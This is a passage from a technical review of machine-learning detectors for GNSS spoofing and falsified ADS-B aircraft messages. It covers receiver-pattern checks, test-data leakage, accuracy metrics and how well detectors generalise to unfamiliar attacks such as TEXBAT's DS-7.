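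The LSTM autoencoder flagged 63.7% of these messages and the three-decoder model 30.1%. The three-decoder model raised the alarm first, before the crew declared the emergency. VAE-SVDD flagged 22.7% of the messages after the declaration and 23.1% of those before it, so it did not distinguish the diversion from normal flight. A controller would want an alarm in this case, but for a spoofing detector it would be a false alarm. How well a model appears to perform therefore depends on whether it is meant to find unusual flights or false messages.

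Jarry, Couellan and Delahaye (2019), in *On the Use of Generative Adversarial Networks for Aircraft Trajectory Generation*, trained a GAN on real approaches to an airport to identify atypical ones. The generated approaches mostly followed the real distribution, but the generator did not reproduce the level segment that aircraft usually fly before their final descent, or keep aircraft on the extended runway centreline from ten nautical miles out. Jarry and colleagues suggest that this may be because it is difficult to get GANs to converge. A detector that compared real flights with this generator's output could flag approaches that follow standard procedure exactly.

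Take-off and approach are difficult for other models too. *A Widely Applicable ADS-B Anomaly Data Detection Method* notes that earlier detectors worked only on a fixed route or during cruise. To address this, it divides each flight into phases before an LSTM learns them, much as Chevrot and colleagues do with their decoders.

### Which receivers heard the message

*Trust the Crowd*, a 2021 paper by Jansen, Niu and colleagues, presents a system that instead checks whether a message could have come from the position it reports. The system looks only at which ground receivers picked up each message, not at arrival times. An aircraft over Munich should reach a different set of receivers from one over Hamburg.

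The researchers divided Europe into squares of about 10 by 10 kilometres. They recorded which of OpenSky's receivers had reported each message as a list of 729 ones and zeros. Decision trees then learned the typical patterns for each square from one day of traffic, nearly 133 million messages. A fixed rule would not work because receivers naturally miss between 10% and 75% of messages. Simpler checks look for impossible values, sudden jumps and mismatches between speed and position.

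Jansen and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack on real tracks. For GNSS spoofing, they changed the reported positions but kept the list of receivers, since the signal still comes from the real aircraft. For forged messages, they kept the track and changed the receiver list. In the third attack, an attacker joins the network with their own receivers and reports messages that no aircraft sent. The detection probability exceeded 95% for forged messages and for GNSS spoofing that turned the reported track by at least five degrees. Results for the third attack were very similar to those for forged messages.

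These results apply only where at least three honest receivers cover the airspace. In February 2020 that was an area equal to about 63% of Europe's, and it excluded the open sea. Detection is also slow, because a false position produces a different pattern only once it is far enough from the true one:

| Angle between true and false track | Attacks detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 65–77% | 37–42 minutes |
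| 5° | 96–97% | 15–17 minutes |
| 45° | 99% | 6–9 minutes |

The ranges cover three ways of averaging the results over time. At 900 kilometres an hour, a five-degree error puts an aircraft about 20 kilometres, or two grid squares, out of place after 15 minutes.

The false-alarm rate was 0%, but only because the researchers set the threshold at the lowest score among their 1,000 normal test tracks. They acknowledge that other flights could still cause false alarms. Detection rates were similar on a second day with worse weather.

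This method has an advantage over track detectors when an aircraft takes an unusual route but reports its true position. When Ryanair 4978 turned towards Minsk, the set of receivers that picked it up would have changed to match its new position, so its messages would have passed the check if enough receivers covered the area. The constant shift of 132 kilometres that all three autoencoders missed should also be easy to detect, because the receivers that picked up the messages would not match the reported position.

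### Comparing many aircraft

Several aircraft with false positions in the same area are stronger evidence of GNSS spoofing than one. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, used this principle on 607 million messages from Northeast Asia. Their method uses conventional statistics, not a neural network:

1. Estimate each aircraft's speed from its reported positions, and select messages that imply more than 650 metres a second.
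2. Fit a smooth curve through the neighbouring positions of the same aircraft, leaving out the suspicious one. Keep the message only if it lies unusually far from both the curve and the previous position.
3. Group the remaining messages by place, altitude and time, and report a group only if it includes at least two aircraft.

The second step is necessary because the clocks in volunteers' receivers drift. A wrong time stamp can make an aircraft appear to travel at an impossible speed even when all its positions are correct.

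Park and colleagues had no labelled attacks, so they tested their method against an official notice to pilots that GPS was unreliable around Incheon, South Korea, valid from 29 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. The method found no groups in the four weeks before the notice, 250 groups involving 817 aircraft while it was valid, and 19 groups in the following month. An earlier method that lacked the second step found 56, 47 and 30 groups in the same three periods. More than 99% of the anomalous messages during the notice still carried a high integrity value, so a monitor that relied on NIC would have missed them.

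The second step may also discard real spoofing. It removed about 94% of the suspicious messages from the period of the notice, treating them as timing errors. But the first step had selected 54,309 messages in that period and only 4,836 in the four weeks before, from a similar amount of traffic. Receiver clocks are unlikely to have become ten times worse just when GPS became unreliable. The second step may discard spoofed messages because a spoofed aircraft sends a long run of false positions, which agree with one another and so lie close to the fitted curve.

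### Where the data and the attacks came from

Most of the tests use genuine tracks that researchers altered afterwards:

| Study | Genuine data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Habler and Shabtai | Tel Aviv–London, Tel Aviv–Milan, Moscow–London, Kyiv–Paris, San Francisco–Washington and Mexico City–Las Vegas, 2017 | Altered tracks |
| Chevrot and colleagues | 1,008 flights on 15 European routes, 2020 | Altered tracks and one real diversion |
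| Ying and colleagues | One site in Seattle | Forgeries transmitted by cable and in a chamber |
| Ngamboé and colleagues | OpenSky data from three days, region not specified | Altered tracks |
| Jansen and colleagues | Europe, February 2020 | Altered positions or lists of receivers |
| Park and colleagues | Northeast Asia, December 2025 to February 2026 | None added; a period of reported interference |

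Altering tracks is safe and gives researchers exact labels, but Chevrot and colleagues acknowledge that the software may leave traces that make the attacks easier to detect. They consider this a greater problem for supervised detectors, which could learn the traces, than for models trained only on genuine flights.

Europe dominates the data because OpenSky has the most receivers there. Much of the data also predates the widespread spoofing that began in autumn 2023. The tracks treated as genuine are therefore more likely to be genuine, but the models have never been exposed to the tracks that spoofing now produces every day.

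### Which kinds of falsification each method can detect

| Method | Real aircraft with a spoofed GNSS receiver | Forged messages |
|---|---|---|
| GANs, autoencoders and classifiers that examine tracks | If the false track moves abnormally | If the forged track moves abnormally |
| SODA, which examines waveforms | No, because the transmitter is genuine | If the forgeries resemble those in training |
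| Patterns of receivers | If the false position is far enough from the true one | If at least three honest receivers cover the area |
| Comparison of many aircraft | If the positions of several aircraft jump | Not designed for this |

A track detector responds the same way to both kinds of falsification, so its alarm does not show whether the aircraft or the message is at fault. This distinction matters because a controller should ignore a ghost aircraft but needs to help a real one that is lost.

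Jansen and colleagues trained a classifier on forged tracks and tracks with GNSS spoofing to tell them apart. Half an hour into an attack, it correctly identified 85.4% of the forged tracks and 78.5% of those with GNSS spoofing. It classified 10.4% of the forged tracks as GNSS spoofing, 7.6% of the tracks with GNSS spoofing as forged, and the rest as normal.

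## What the published accuracy figures measure

Many of the detectors described so far have a headline figure close to 100%. Four of these figures look as if one could rank them:

| Detector | Headline figure | What counts as one sample | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN of Li and colleagues | Over 98% detection probability | The result of an acquisition search | Simulated signals with peaks more than half a chip apart |
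| GANSAT | 99.5% accuracy | A piece of raw signal | The researchers' own recordings and spoofer |
| Transformer of Hao and colleagues | 100% accuracy | A set of tracking measurements | Three public datasets |
| VAE of Iqbal and colleagues (2023) | 98% detection probability, 2.5% false alarms | A fiftieth of a second | DS-7, absent from training |

The VAE's accuracy figure is among the lowest, but its test was probably the hardest, because DS-7 is a subtle attack and the VAE had not been trained on any attacks.

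### How the choice of measure changes the score

Accuracy is the share of all samples that a detector classifies correctly, so it depends on how many of them are spoofed. In *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, 21.96% of the test signal is spoofed, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 78% accurate. Munir (2026), in *Machine Learning Based Strategy to Detect Meaconing attacks in GNSS*, used a GPS recording in which 4,550 of 6,720 samples come from a meaconing attack, the delayed rebroadcast of genuine signals. A detector that always raised an alarm would be 68% accurate on that recording. Because accuracy depends on the share of spoofed samples, Pettersson (2026) also reports balanced accuracy in *Detection of Ongoing GPS Spoofing Using A Convolutional Neural Network*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection probability and the share of authentic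 samples that the detector accepts, so a detector that always or never raised an alarm would score 50%.

The F1 score depends on class balance too. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested a neural-network classifier, not a GAN, that compares a car's GNSS positions with its onboard motion sensors:

| Test data | Spoofed samples | Missed | False alarms | F1 score |
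|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out driving segments | About 15% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 0.954 |
| One continuous drive | About 65% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 0.978 |

The drive has the higher F1 score even though its false-alarm rate is more than three times as high. If only 15% of its samples had been spoofed, the same error rates would have given an F1 score of about 0.90.

The detection probability also depends on whether samples or attacks are counted. The drive yields 627 overlapping samples but contains only two attacks. The classifier caught 97% of the spoofed samples and both attacks, so its detection probability is 97% per sample or 100% per attack, though the second figure is based on just two cases.

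A score can also depend on a threshold that suits only the test data. On recordings from another location, the same classifier had an ROC-AUC of 0.9999, so some threshold would have separated spoofed from authentic samples almost perfectly. But at the threshold Sabir and colleagues had fixed in advance, it wrongly flagged 12.6% of the authentic samples. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a common way to set a threshold by calculating it from an acceptable false-alarm probability. That probability holds only while authentic signals behave as the designer assumed.

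### Four meanings of "unseen data"

Researchers often report accuracy on unseen data, which can refer to any of four tests:

| Test data | What they share with the training data | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from the same recording | Receiver, site, attack and neighbouring moments | The detector can fill gaps in a recording it knows |
| A later part of the same recording | Receiver, site, attack and recording session | The detector keeps working as that recording continues |
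| Another attack scenario | Often the receiver and site | The detector recognises an attack it has not met |
| Another site or receiver | Only the general type of signal | The detector works outside its original set-up |

In *Exploring Multi-Channel GPS Receivers for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on UAVs*, for example, the researchers split the data from each of three drone missions at random 50 times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They then merged the missions to assess how well the detector generalises. If they also split the merged data at random, they tested the detector only on missions that were already in its training data.

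Testing on a later part of a recording can leave the test set without authentic signals. In Munir's recording, the attack begins after 155 of 480 seconds, so the last 30% contains no authentic signal. Munir instead divided the recording into continuous blocks of time and used different blocks for training and testing.

The VAE's test on DS-7 used a different attack scenario but the same site and receiver. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) describes a test with different receivers. The researchers trained a detector on drives recorded with one smartphone model and tested it on other models and other drives.

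Sabir and colleagues are unusually explicit about these differences. They held out whole stretches of driving for testing, but they do not treat the result as evidence that the detector works in other locations. They also warn against ranking their detector (F1 score 0.954) strictly above an earlier one tested on the same dataset (0.948), because the earlier researchers split the data sample by sample.

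### How one minute becomes 15,000 samples

In *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Marata, Sankari and colleagues (2025) took 60 seconds of clean signal and 60 seconds of spoofed signal for each dataset and cut each minute into 15,000 pieces of 4 milliseconds.

All the pieces from one spoofed minute were recorded with the same receiver and antenna during the same attack. The satellites' positions in the sky also barely change, since a GPS satellite covers only half a degree of its orbit in a minute. If a researcher puts a random 80% of these pieces into the training set, about 96% of the test pieces will have been recorded 4 milliseconds before or after a training piece.

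The result is data leakage, where training gives the detector information about the test data that it would not have in use. Suppose the receiver warmed up between the clean minute and the spoofed one, which raised its noise level slightly. A network could learn to tell the two minutes apart by their noise and classify every test piece correctly without learning anything about spoofing. An input that records the time, such as the time stamp in Asif and colleagues' drone data, makes this even easier.

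The number of samples also makes the result look more certain than it is. If the 15,000 samples were independent, a measured detection probability of 98% would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. But they are all pieces of the same minute, which counts as only one observation of attacks in general. Even a correctly calculated margin would apply only to other pieces of that minute.

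### Evidence of leakage in radio data

The clearest measurements come from related radio problems. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) trained a classifier to tell two drone models apart by their radio signals, using four recordings of each. When Shulman split short segments of the recordings at random into training and test sets, the F1 score averaged over the two models was 0.74. When Shulman held out whole recordings for testing, the score fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing.

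Shulman explains the effect with a model in which each sample is a list of numbers:

x = m_y + ν_r + ε

Here m_y depends on the class y, ν_r is an offset shared by all samples from recording r, and ε is noise that varies from sample to sample. Only m_y helps to classify a new recording. But if there are fewer recordings than features, a linear boundary can almost always separate the offsets by class, however the recordings are labelled. A classifier can then label a sample by matching it to a recording in the training data. In a simulation with 20 features and eight recordings per class, the best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65%. When the offsets were large, the measured accuracy was 100% with random splits and about 50% with splits by recording.

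Leakage made little difference to an easier task in the same study, detecting whether any drone was present. The ROC-AUC was 0.985 with the random split and 0.978 with the stricter split. However, the dataset has only one recording without a drone, so even the stricter split had to put parts of that recording in both the training and test sets.

Separating the training and test data in time may not be enough. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (*The Day-After-Tomorrow*, 2023) trained a CNN to recognise six radio transmitters of the same model by their hardware fingerprints. This kind of distortion may also explain GANSAT's results. A cable connected each transmitter to the receiver, which ruled out reflections and most other changes in the radio channel. When the training and test data came from the same uninterrupted three-day recordings, accuracy was about 99%, even across different days.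 When the researchers switched the radios off and on between recordings, average accuracy was between 30% and 60%, compared with 17% for guessing.

AlHazbi and colleagues attribute the loss to the restart. Their uninterrupted data contain only one recording per transmitter, so the network may also have learned to recognise recordings instead of transmitters. Either way, a test on a later part of the same recording would not have revealed the problem. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) describes the same limitation in power-grid data, where each type of attack had its own recording session. The researchers split their data chronologically but still treat their scores as an upper bound.

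Such losses can be avoided. AlHazbi and colleagues raised accuracy on the cable to above 90% by averaging the signal into images and training on at least five separate runs. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a system that had adapted to new conditions with a few extra samples identified known transmitters 81.5% of the time on the same day and 81.3% on a different day.

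The GNSS evidence is more mixed. Munir's recording contains signals from 14 satellites, each with its own normal signal strength and noise, so a random split lets a classifier learn what is normal for each one. Munir treats that split only as a first check. Accuracy was 94% with a random split and 95% when the training and test data came from separate blocks of time, so leakage from neighbouring samples was probably small. However, the two results come from different types of classifier, and both rest on one recording of one attack.

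Pettersson's CNN had a balanced accuracy of up to 99% within one collection of recordings, but was close to chance on others. Pettersson's tables mark the tests that drew on the same recording as the training data, which makes the scores easier to interpret. The drop reflects more than leakage between training and test data, because the collections also differ in their attacks and equipment.

### The missing cross-tests

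Marata and colleagues use the term cross-testing for tests on datasets completely different from the training data, such as those with other recording conditions and spoofing parameters. They compare 12 earlier studies that use machine learning to detect spoofing or identify transmitters, and mark 10 as having no cross-testing.

The ten studies that did not cross-test include all three that the table labels as using GANs. Only one of these, GANSAT, concerns GNSS. The others deal with spread-spectrum radios and with LoRa, a radio technology for low-power devices. One of the two studies that did cross-test is a 2024 paper by Iqbal, Aman and Sikdar. The table does not label it as using a GAN, but it appears to have introduced their VAE-GAN, so at least one GNSS detector containing a GAN has probably been cross-tested.

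"No cross-testing" means that the test is missing, not that the detector failed it. Two of the ten studies used several datasets, but that alone does not count as cross-testing. Training and testing a detector separately on each dataset shows only that the design can fit each one. The same limitation may apply to the 100% that Hao and colleagues report on three public datasets.

The table introduces the researchers' own method and is not a systematic review. It omits *Spotr* (2020), for instance, which trained a fingerprinting detector on the SatGrid dataset and tested it on TEXBAT.

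Marata and colleagues' own detector, a CNN, was more than 95% accurate on several TEXBAT and OAKBAT datasets after adapting to each new dataset with a few labelled samples. Fast adaptation is useful once someone has identified an attack, but this test is easier than detecting an attack with no examples, especially since the labelled samples come from the same dataset as the test samples.

### Why most alarms can be false

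Test sets usually contain far more spoofing than a receiver would meet in most places. Half of the samples in the comparison by Talaei Khoei and colleagues were spoofed, for example. If p is the share of samples that are spoofed, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

A detector with a detection probability of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, roughly the VAE's results on DS-7, would raise mostly false alarms if one sample in 1,000 were spoofed. Among 100,000 samples, it would flag 98 of the 100 spoofed ones and about 2,498 of the 99,900 authentic ones, so only 3.8% of its alarms would be true. On a test set that was half spoofed, 97.5% of its alarms would be true.

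Requiring several consecutive flags can greatly reduce false alarms. Munir counts an attack as detected only after three consecutive positive samples. If errors in the example were independent, the detector would falsely flag three genuine samples in a row with a probability of 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000, but would still flag every sample in 94% of spoofed runs of three. If one run in 1,000 were spoofed, about 98% of alarms would be true.

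But errors tend to persist. A reflection from a building can distort a signal for several seconds, whereas three of the VAE's samples span only 60 milliseconds. If each false flag were followed by another 90% of the time, the false-alarm rate for three flags in a row would still be 2%, and only about 4% of the alarms would be true.

Habler and Shabtai's autoencoder for aircraft tracks shows this persistence in real data. Requiring 15 flags in a row still left a false alarm rate of up to 1.28%, partly because successive windows shared most of their messages. If the errors had been independent, there would have been practically no false alarms.

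Comparing several receivers does not always solve the problem either. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026), which concerns clocks in mobile-phone networks, notes that temperature cycles or maintenance can make several clocks drift together, much as spoofing would. It proposes adding different kinds of evidence, such as the size of the drift and maintenance records.

Missed detections also cluster in time. Most of the time-series VAE's misses on DS-7 fell within one half-minute period, and collecting more samples during that period would not have helped.

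### What a controlled test can establish

Researchers have good reasons to begin with controlled data. Broadcasting counterfeit GNSS signals outdoors could mislead other users, and Pettersson notes that even the public recordings use simulated spoofing signals because real attacks are not available for controlled experiments. Controlled data also have exact labels, and they let researchers repeat each other's tests and rule out detectors that fail under these favourable conditions before running a field trial.

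Simulation can remove some of the clues that cause leakage. In *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, each training step presents the network with the same measurements twice, once with an attack and once without, which real recordings alone do not allow. Everything else is identical, so the network can't tell the two apart by recognising the recording.

A high score on controlled data shows that the network can separate spoofed and genuine signals in that set-up. If the data were split randomly into training and test sets, the network may be doing so by detecting differences between recording sessions instead of the spoofing.

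Such tests can also compare two designs if the data are difficult enough to reveal a difference between them. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (2025) reports that adding altered copies of the training samples did not change accuracy when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but significantly improved it when they came from different ones. A researcher who ran only the first test would have had no reason to keep the technique.

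## Why detectors miss attacks unlike those they were trained on

A detector generalises across attack types if it recognises attacks that differ in kind from those in its training data. Researchers usually test this by leaving one attack scenario out of training and running the detector on it. Enan and colleagues call such attacks "zero-day", meaning the detector was not trained on them.

Detectors miss unfamiliar attacks for two reasons. A classifier trained on labelled attacks may rely on features that the new attack lacks, in which case more varied attacks in the training data can help. A detector trained only on authentic signals may miss an attack that closely resembles those signals, and it probably needs better measurements to tell them apart.

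### Learning the marks of known attacks

In TEXBAT's DS-2 scenario the counterfeit signal is 10 dB stronger than the authentic one, and in DS-3 it is 1.3 dB stronger. Suppose a classifier uses only signal strength, measured when the receiver is tracking the counterfeit and the two correlation peaks are more than a chip apart. If trained on authentic signals and DS-2, it might put its boundary halfway between them, at 5 dB above normal. It would then catch all of DS-2 and miss all of DS-3. If trained on DS-3 instead of DS-2, it would put the boundary at about 0.65 dB and catch both attacks, provided that authentic signals vary by less than that.

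Cross-tests show the same asymmetry. Marata and colleagues summarise their earlier comparison of four machine-learning algorithms on TEXBAT and OAKBAT. Accuracy in cross-tests ranged from 52% to 99.9%, and training on complex attacks gave better results than training on simple ones. A CNN did best, but they still considered its cross-test accuracy insufficient.

Real classifiers use more than signal strength, but the attacks differ in other measurements too. Enan and colleagues plotted several of these for the three scenarios that shift a stationary receiver's time:

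| Scenario | Counterfeit carrier | Carrier-to-noise ratio | Doppler shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-2 | Not locked to the authentic frequency | Changes most | Changes clearly |
| DS-3 | Same frequency | Changes at first, then moves back towards normal | Hardly changes |
| DS-7 | Same frequency and phase | Changes least | Hardly changes |

A classifier that has learned from DS-2 to look for an abnormal Doppler shift will find nothing of the kind in DS-3 or DS-7.

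Detectors that don't use neural networks can have this weakness too. Some conventional detectors compare how probable a measurement is if the signal is authentic with how probable it is if the signal is spoofed. Enan and colleagues point out that this comparison can mislead if the real attack differs from the assumed one. A GAN's discriminator can fail similarly when an attack does not resemble the generator's output, as in the earlier one-feature example. Among ADS-B detectors, SODA's waveform classifier missed most replayed waveforms after training on other kinds of forgery.

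Pettersson's CNN, an ordinary classifier, was less accurate on attacks just outside the range of its training data. Pettersson first trained it on simulated attacks in which the counterfeit signal was 1 to 11 dB stronger than the authentic one, then tested it on five OAKBAT attacks. Balanced accuracy was 86–87% on the three attacks with a power advantage inside that range, and 79–80% on the two below it, at 0.4 and 0.8 dB. The network also wrongly flagged 28% of the samples in a recording without spoofing.

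Further training on three of the OAKBAT attacks, including the two weakest, raised balanced accuracy on the other two to 97% and 99%. But those two were not very different from the training attacks. Their power advantages were 1.3 and 9.9 dB, within the training range of 0.4 to 10 dB. The false alarm rate on the clean recording fell to 11%, which is still far too high for practical use.

Pettersson suspects that the network uses different clues at different power levels. When the counterfeit signal is only slightly stronger than the authentic one, both correlation peaks may be visible. When it is much stronger, the authentic peak disappears into the noise, and the network may react to an unusually quiet background or a narrow peak. Pettersson suggests that the hardest attacks to detect might be those at intermediate power levels, where neither kind of clue is present. Pettersson does not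 test this explanation by examining which parts of the input the network relies on.

### How 44% and 98% can both describe DS-7

Marata and colleagues also report cross-test results for a 2024 framework by Iqbal, Aman and Sikdar, which appears to be their VAE-GAN. They say it was over 99% accurate when the training and test data were similar, but 62% to 78% accurate in cross-tests, and only 44% on DS-7. Since 44% is outside that range, the range may consist of averages over several scenarios.

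The VAE that the same group published in 2023 detected 98% of the spoofed samples in DS-7. The difference between the two detectors does not explain the gap, because Iqbal and colleagues also published results for the VAE-GAN on DS-7. Even at the strictest setting, the VAE-GAN's accuracy was far above 44%.

The 44% probably belongs to a supervised classifier that the 2024 study used for comparison. Marata and colleagues mention that the best cross-test results came from training on several datasets, which fits a classifier better than a model that trains only on authentic signals. The arithmetic also fits, since the VAE-GAN's reported gain of "over 50%" implies a figure of about 45% for the supervised method if it means percentage points. (Accuracy and detection probability are almost the same on DS-7, because about 96% of its samples are spoofed.)

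On this reading, the two figures come from different kinds of detector, and other studies found a similar gap between them:

| Study | Trained only on authentic signals | Classifier not trained on DS-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and colleagues, 2023 | 98% (VAE) | 36% |
| Iqbal and colleagues, 2024 | About 95% (VAE-GAN) | Probably 44% |
| Enan and colleagues, 2025 | 98% (hybrid autoencoder) | 46% |

All the figures are for DS-7. A score of 44% means that the classifier labelled more than half of the spoofed samples as authentic. It does not mean that the classifier was guessing, since a detector that always raised an alarm would have been 96% accurate. The receiver's measurements probably did contain evidence of the attack, because accuracy exceeded 99% when the training data were similar to the test data. Some of that accuracy may be due to leakage, but the models trained on authentic signals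 also detected the attack.

These models do better on DS-7 because they can flag deviations of any kind, whether or not a known attack caused them. For the same reason, they also flag harmless changes. They also had an advantage in these tests, because DS-7 starts from the clean recording they were trained on.

Enan and colleagues argue that a detector that catches DS-2, DS-3 and DS-7 without prior knowledge of them should also catch unknown attacks of the same type. The three attacks differ in subtlety, but they come from one laboratory, and all shift a stationary receiver's time by gradually moving the correlation peak. Catching all three is good evidence that the detector would catch another attack of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it would catch one that works differently. There is even less evidence that the GAN Li and colleagues applied to acquisition would catch unknown attacks,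 because they tested it only on synthetic data.

### When an attack looks authentic

However it is trained, a detector cannot detect an attack that leaves its inputs unchanged. The autoencoders that missed the aircraft track shifted by 132 kilometres received only the distances between positions, which the shift left almost unchanged.

Most subtle attacks change the inputs a little, and there is a limit on how well any detector can then perform. Let p_authentic(x) and p_spoofed(x) be the probability densities of the inputs in the two cases. For every detector that uses only these inputs,

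detection probability − false-alarm rate ≤ ½ ∫ |p_authentic(x) − p_spoofed(x)| dx

The right-hand side is 1 if the two distributions never overlap and 0 if they are identical. A GAN, an autoencoder and a classifier that receive the same inputs share the same limit. Better training can bring a detector closer to that limit, but only different inputs can raise the limit itself.

In *Reinforcement Learning for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Noman Chowdhury, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source autoencoder on six TEXBAT attacks. Its scores ranged from 100% on DS-2 and DS-8 to 0% on DS-7, with 75% on DS-3. All six scores are multiples of 12.5%, so they may be the share of eight satellite channels that raised an alarm rather than the share of spoofed samples detected.

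The contrast between DS-7 and DS-8 is strange, because the two attacks are the same except that the spoofer in DS-8 has to guess the data bits. The autoencoder may have reacted to side effects of the guessing, or to some difference between the recordings that has nothing to do with spoofing. In either case, its 100% result on DS-8 is weak evidence that it can detect this type of attack.

Noman Chowdhury and colleagues trained their own classifier by rewarding it for correct answers. It labels each sample as clean or as one of six attacks. They doubled the reward for DS-7 and DS-8 because these attacks are the hardest to recognise. The classifier flagged 93% of the DS-7 samples as some kind of attack, but it also flagged about 17% of the clean samples, mostly by mistaking them for DS-7. So even with labelled examples of DS-7, the classifier could not cleanly separate the attack from authentic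 signals using its nine measurements per satellite.

The researchers conclude that their method generalises to unseen attacks, but they did not test this. All six attacks were in the training data, and the test samples came from the same recordings as the training samples. Each class also came from a separate recording, and the receiver's time is one of the inputs, so the classifier could have partly learned to tell the recordings apart.

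Better measurements considerably improve detection on DS-7, as the time-series VAE's extra correlators showed. Iqbal and colleagues compared their VAE with four conventional detectors on DS-7, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate. The conventional detectors caught between 54% and 79% of the spoofed samples, and the VAE caught 90%.

The detector with the lowest score relies on standard measures of the correlation peak's shape. It reacts only while the counterfeit peak is moving away from the authentic one, and its detection probability quickly falls to zero once they are more than a chip apart. Most of the VAE's misses come early in this movement. Using the two together might catch some of what each misses alone, but Iqbal and colleagues did not test this.

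### Learning to adapt from a few examples

Marata and colleagues propose meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to a new task. Their detector is a CNN, not a GAN. It receives a spectrogram of the raw signal, which shows how the signal's power is spread over frequency and time, together with the code phase from the receiver's tracking stage. In outline, the method works as follows:

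1. Take several known attack scenarios. Divide the labelled samples from each into a support set and a query set.
2. Starting from the weights θ, adjust the network slightly to fit one scenario's support set: θ′ = θ − α·∇L_support(θ). L_support is the network's error on that set, and α sets the size of the adjustment.
3. Measure the error of the adjusted network on the query set. Change the starting weights θ so that this error, added up over all the scenarios, becomes smaller.
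4. When a new scenario appears, adjust the network to a small support set from that scenario, and then classify the remaining samples.

Ordinary training optimizes a detector's weights for the known attacks, whereas meta-learning optimizes them so that a few adjustments are enough to fit any one of those attacks. The hope is that a few adjustments will also be enough for an unfamiliar attack.

The researchers trained the network on DS-2 and DS-3 in one experiment and on DS-2 and DS-8 in another. They report over 99% accuracy on every scenario they tested, including DS-7, but give a more cautious figure of 95% in their summary. The second experiment reveals little about DS-7 because DS-8 is so similar to it. The first is a better test because DS-7 is subtler than both DS-2 and DS-3.

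But the network still receives labelled examples of DS-7 before it has to recognise the attack, although these can be very few. With five labelled samples of each class (20 milliseconds per class), the meta-learner's error measure fell below 0.1, while that of an ordinary CNN stayed above 0.6. If this measure is the usual cross-entropy, the ordinary CNN had learned almost nothing, because guessing between two classes would give 0.69.

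Someone must still know which 20 milliseconds are spoofed, so the method cannot detect a spoofer's first attack. It could be useful against a spoofer that stays active for months, as the one at Rostov did, because examples from the first incident would help to recognise later ones. Comparing its accuracy with that of a VAE or VAE-GAN would be unfair, because those models receive no labelled attacks.

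The small support set may also help the network tell the minute of authentic signal from the minute of spoofed signal without detecting any spoofing. A satellite's code phase changes as the satellite moves. If its distance from the receiver changes by 300 metres a second, the code phase shifts by about 60 chips in a minute. If the two minutes come from different times, a few labelled samples could be enough for the network to learn which code phases belong to which minute.

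Adding the code phase to the spectrograms reduced the error measure about tenfold in one comparison. The code phase may contain evidence of spoofing, or it may identify the minute in which the data were recorded. Repeating the procedure with two minutes of authentic data, one falsely labelled as spoofed, could show which. If the network could still separate the two minutes, its accuracy on real attacks would not be evidence that it had detected spoofing.

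The OAKBAT results add less variety than one might expect, because OAKBAT's scenarios os2 to os6 use the same power advantages as TEXBAT's DS-2 to DS-6 (10, 1.3, 0.4, 9.9 and 0.8 dB). Marata and colleagues used os2, os3 and os6. The first two closely match DS-2 and DS-3, which the network was trained on in the first experiment, so they test the network on different equipment more than on different attacks.

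### Adding a physical rule

In June 2026, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, China, published a different remedy in *Satellite Navigation*. They trained a CNN to take into account a physical relationship between two of the receiver's measurements. Like the meta-learner, the CNN is a classifier and does not use a GAN.

A receiver can measure changes in its distance from a satellite in two ways. One is the change in pseudorange, Δρ, which it gets from the code. The other comes from counting the cycles of the carrier wave, each of which is about 19 centimetres long on the main civil GPS frequency. If N is the number of cycles by which the distance has grown and λ is the length of one cycle, an authentic signal should satisfy

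Δρ − λ·N ≈ 0

over a short period. DS-3 shows how spoofing can break this rule. The counterfeit code moves away at 1.2 metres a second, while the counterfeit carrier keeps the frequency of the authentic one. After ten seconds the two measurements should therefore disagree by about 12 metres.

The simplest way to use this rule would be to give the network the disagreement as an extra input. TranSpread's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release about the study, explains that the researchers also changed the training objective. In general form, such an objective is

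L = L_classification + μ·L_physics

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises predictions that conflict with the physical rule, such as classifying a signal as authentic when its code and carrier clearly disagree. The weight μ determines how much the rule counts. The rule is meant to stop the network from relying on accidental features of the training attacks.

The network's average accuracy was over 98% when the training and test data came from the same scenarios. On ten unseen scenarios, its "accuracy retention rate" was above 92.7%. This term presumably means accuracy on unseen scenarios divided by accuracy on known ones, in which case a detector with 98% accuracy on known scenarios and a 92.7% retention rate would be about 91% accurate on unseen ones.

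TranSpread also gives the network's lead over other models, without specifying whether the percentages are relative. The table shows what retention rates they would imply if the network's own rate was 92.7%:

| Model | Lead of the new network | Implied rate, lead in percentage points | Implied rate, relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.4% | 83% | 85% |
| LSTM | 18.4% | 74% | 78% |
| Ordinary CNN | 23.5% | 69% | 75% |
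| Support vector machine | 28.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Conventional code–carrier detector | 46.2% | 47% | 63% |

According to the press release, accuracy can fall to around 50% in unseen scenarios, but the neural networks in this comparison did better than that on average, so the 50% more likely describes the worst cases. The Transformer did fairly well without any physical rule, so part of the difference between detectors comes from their general design.

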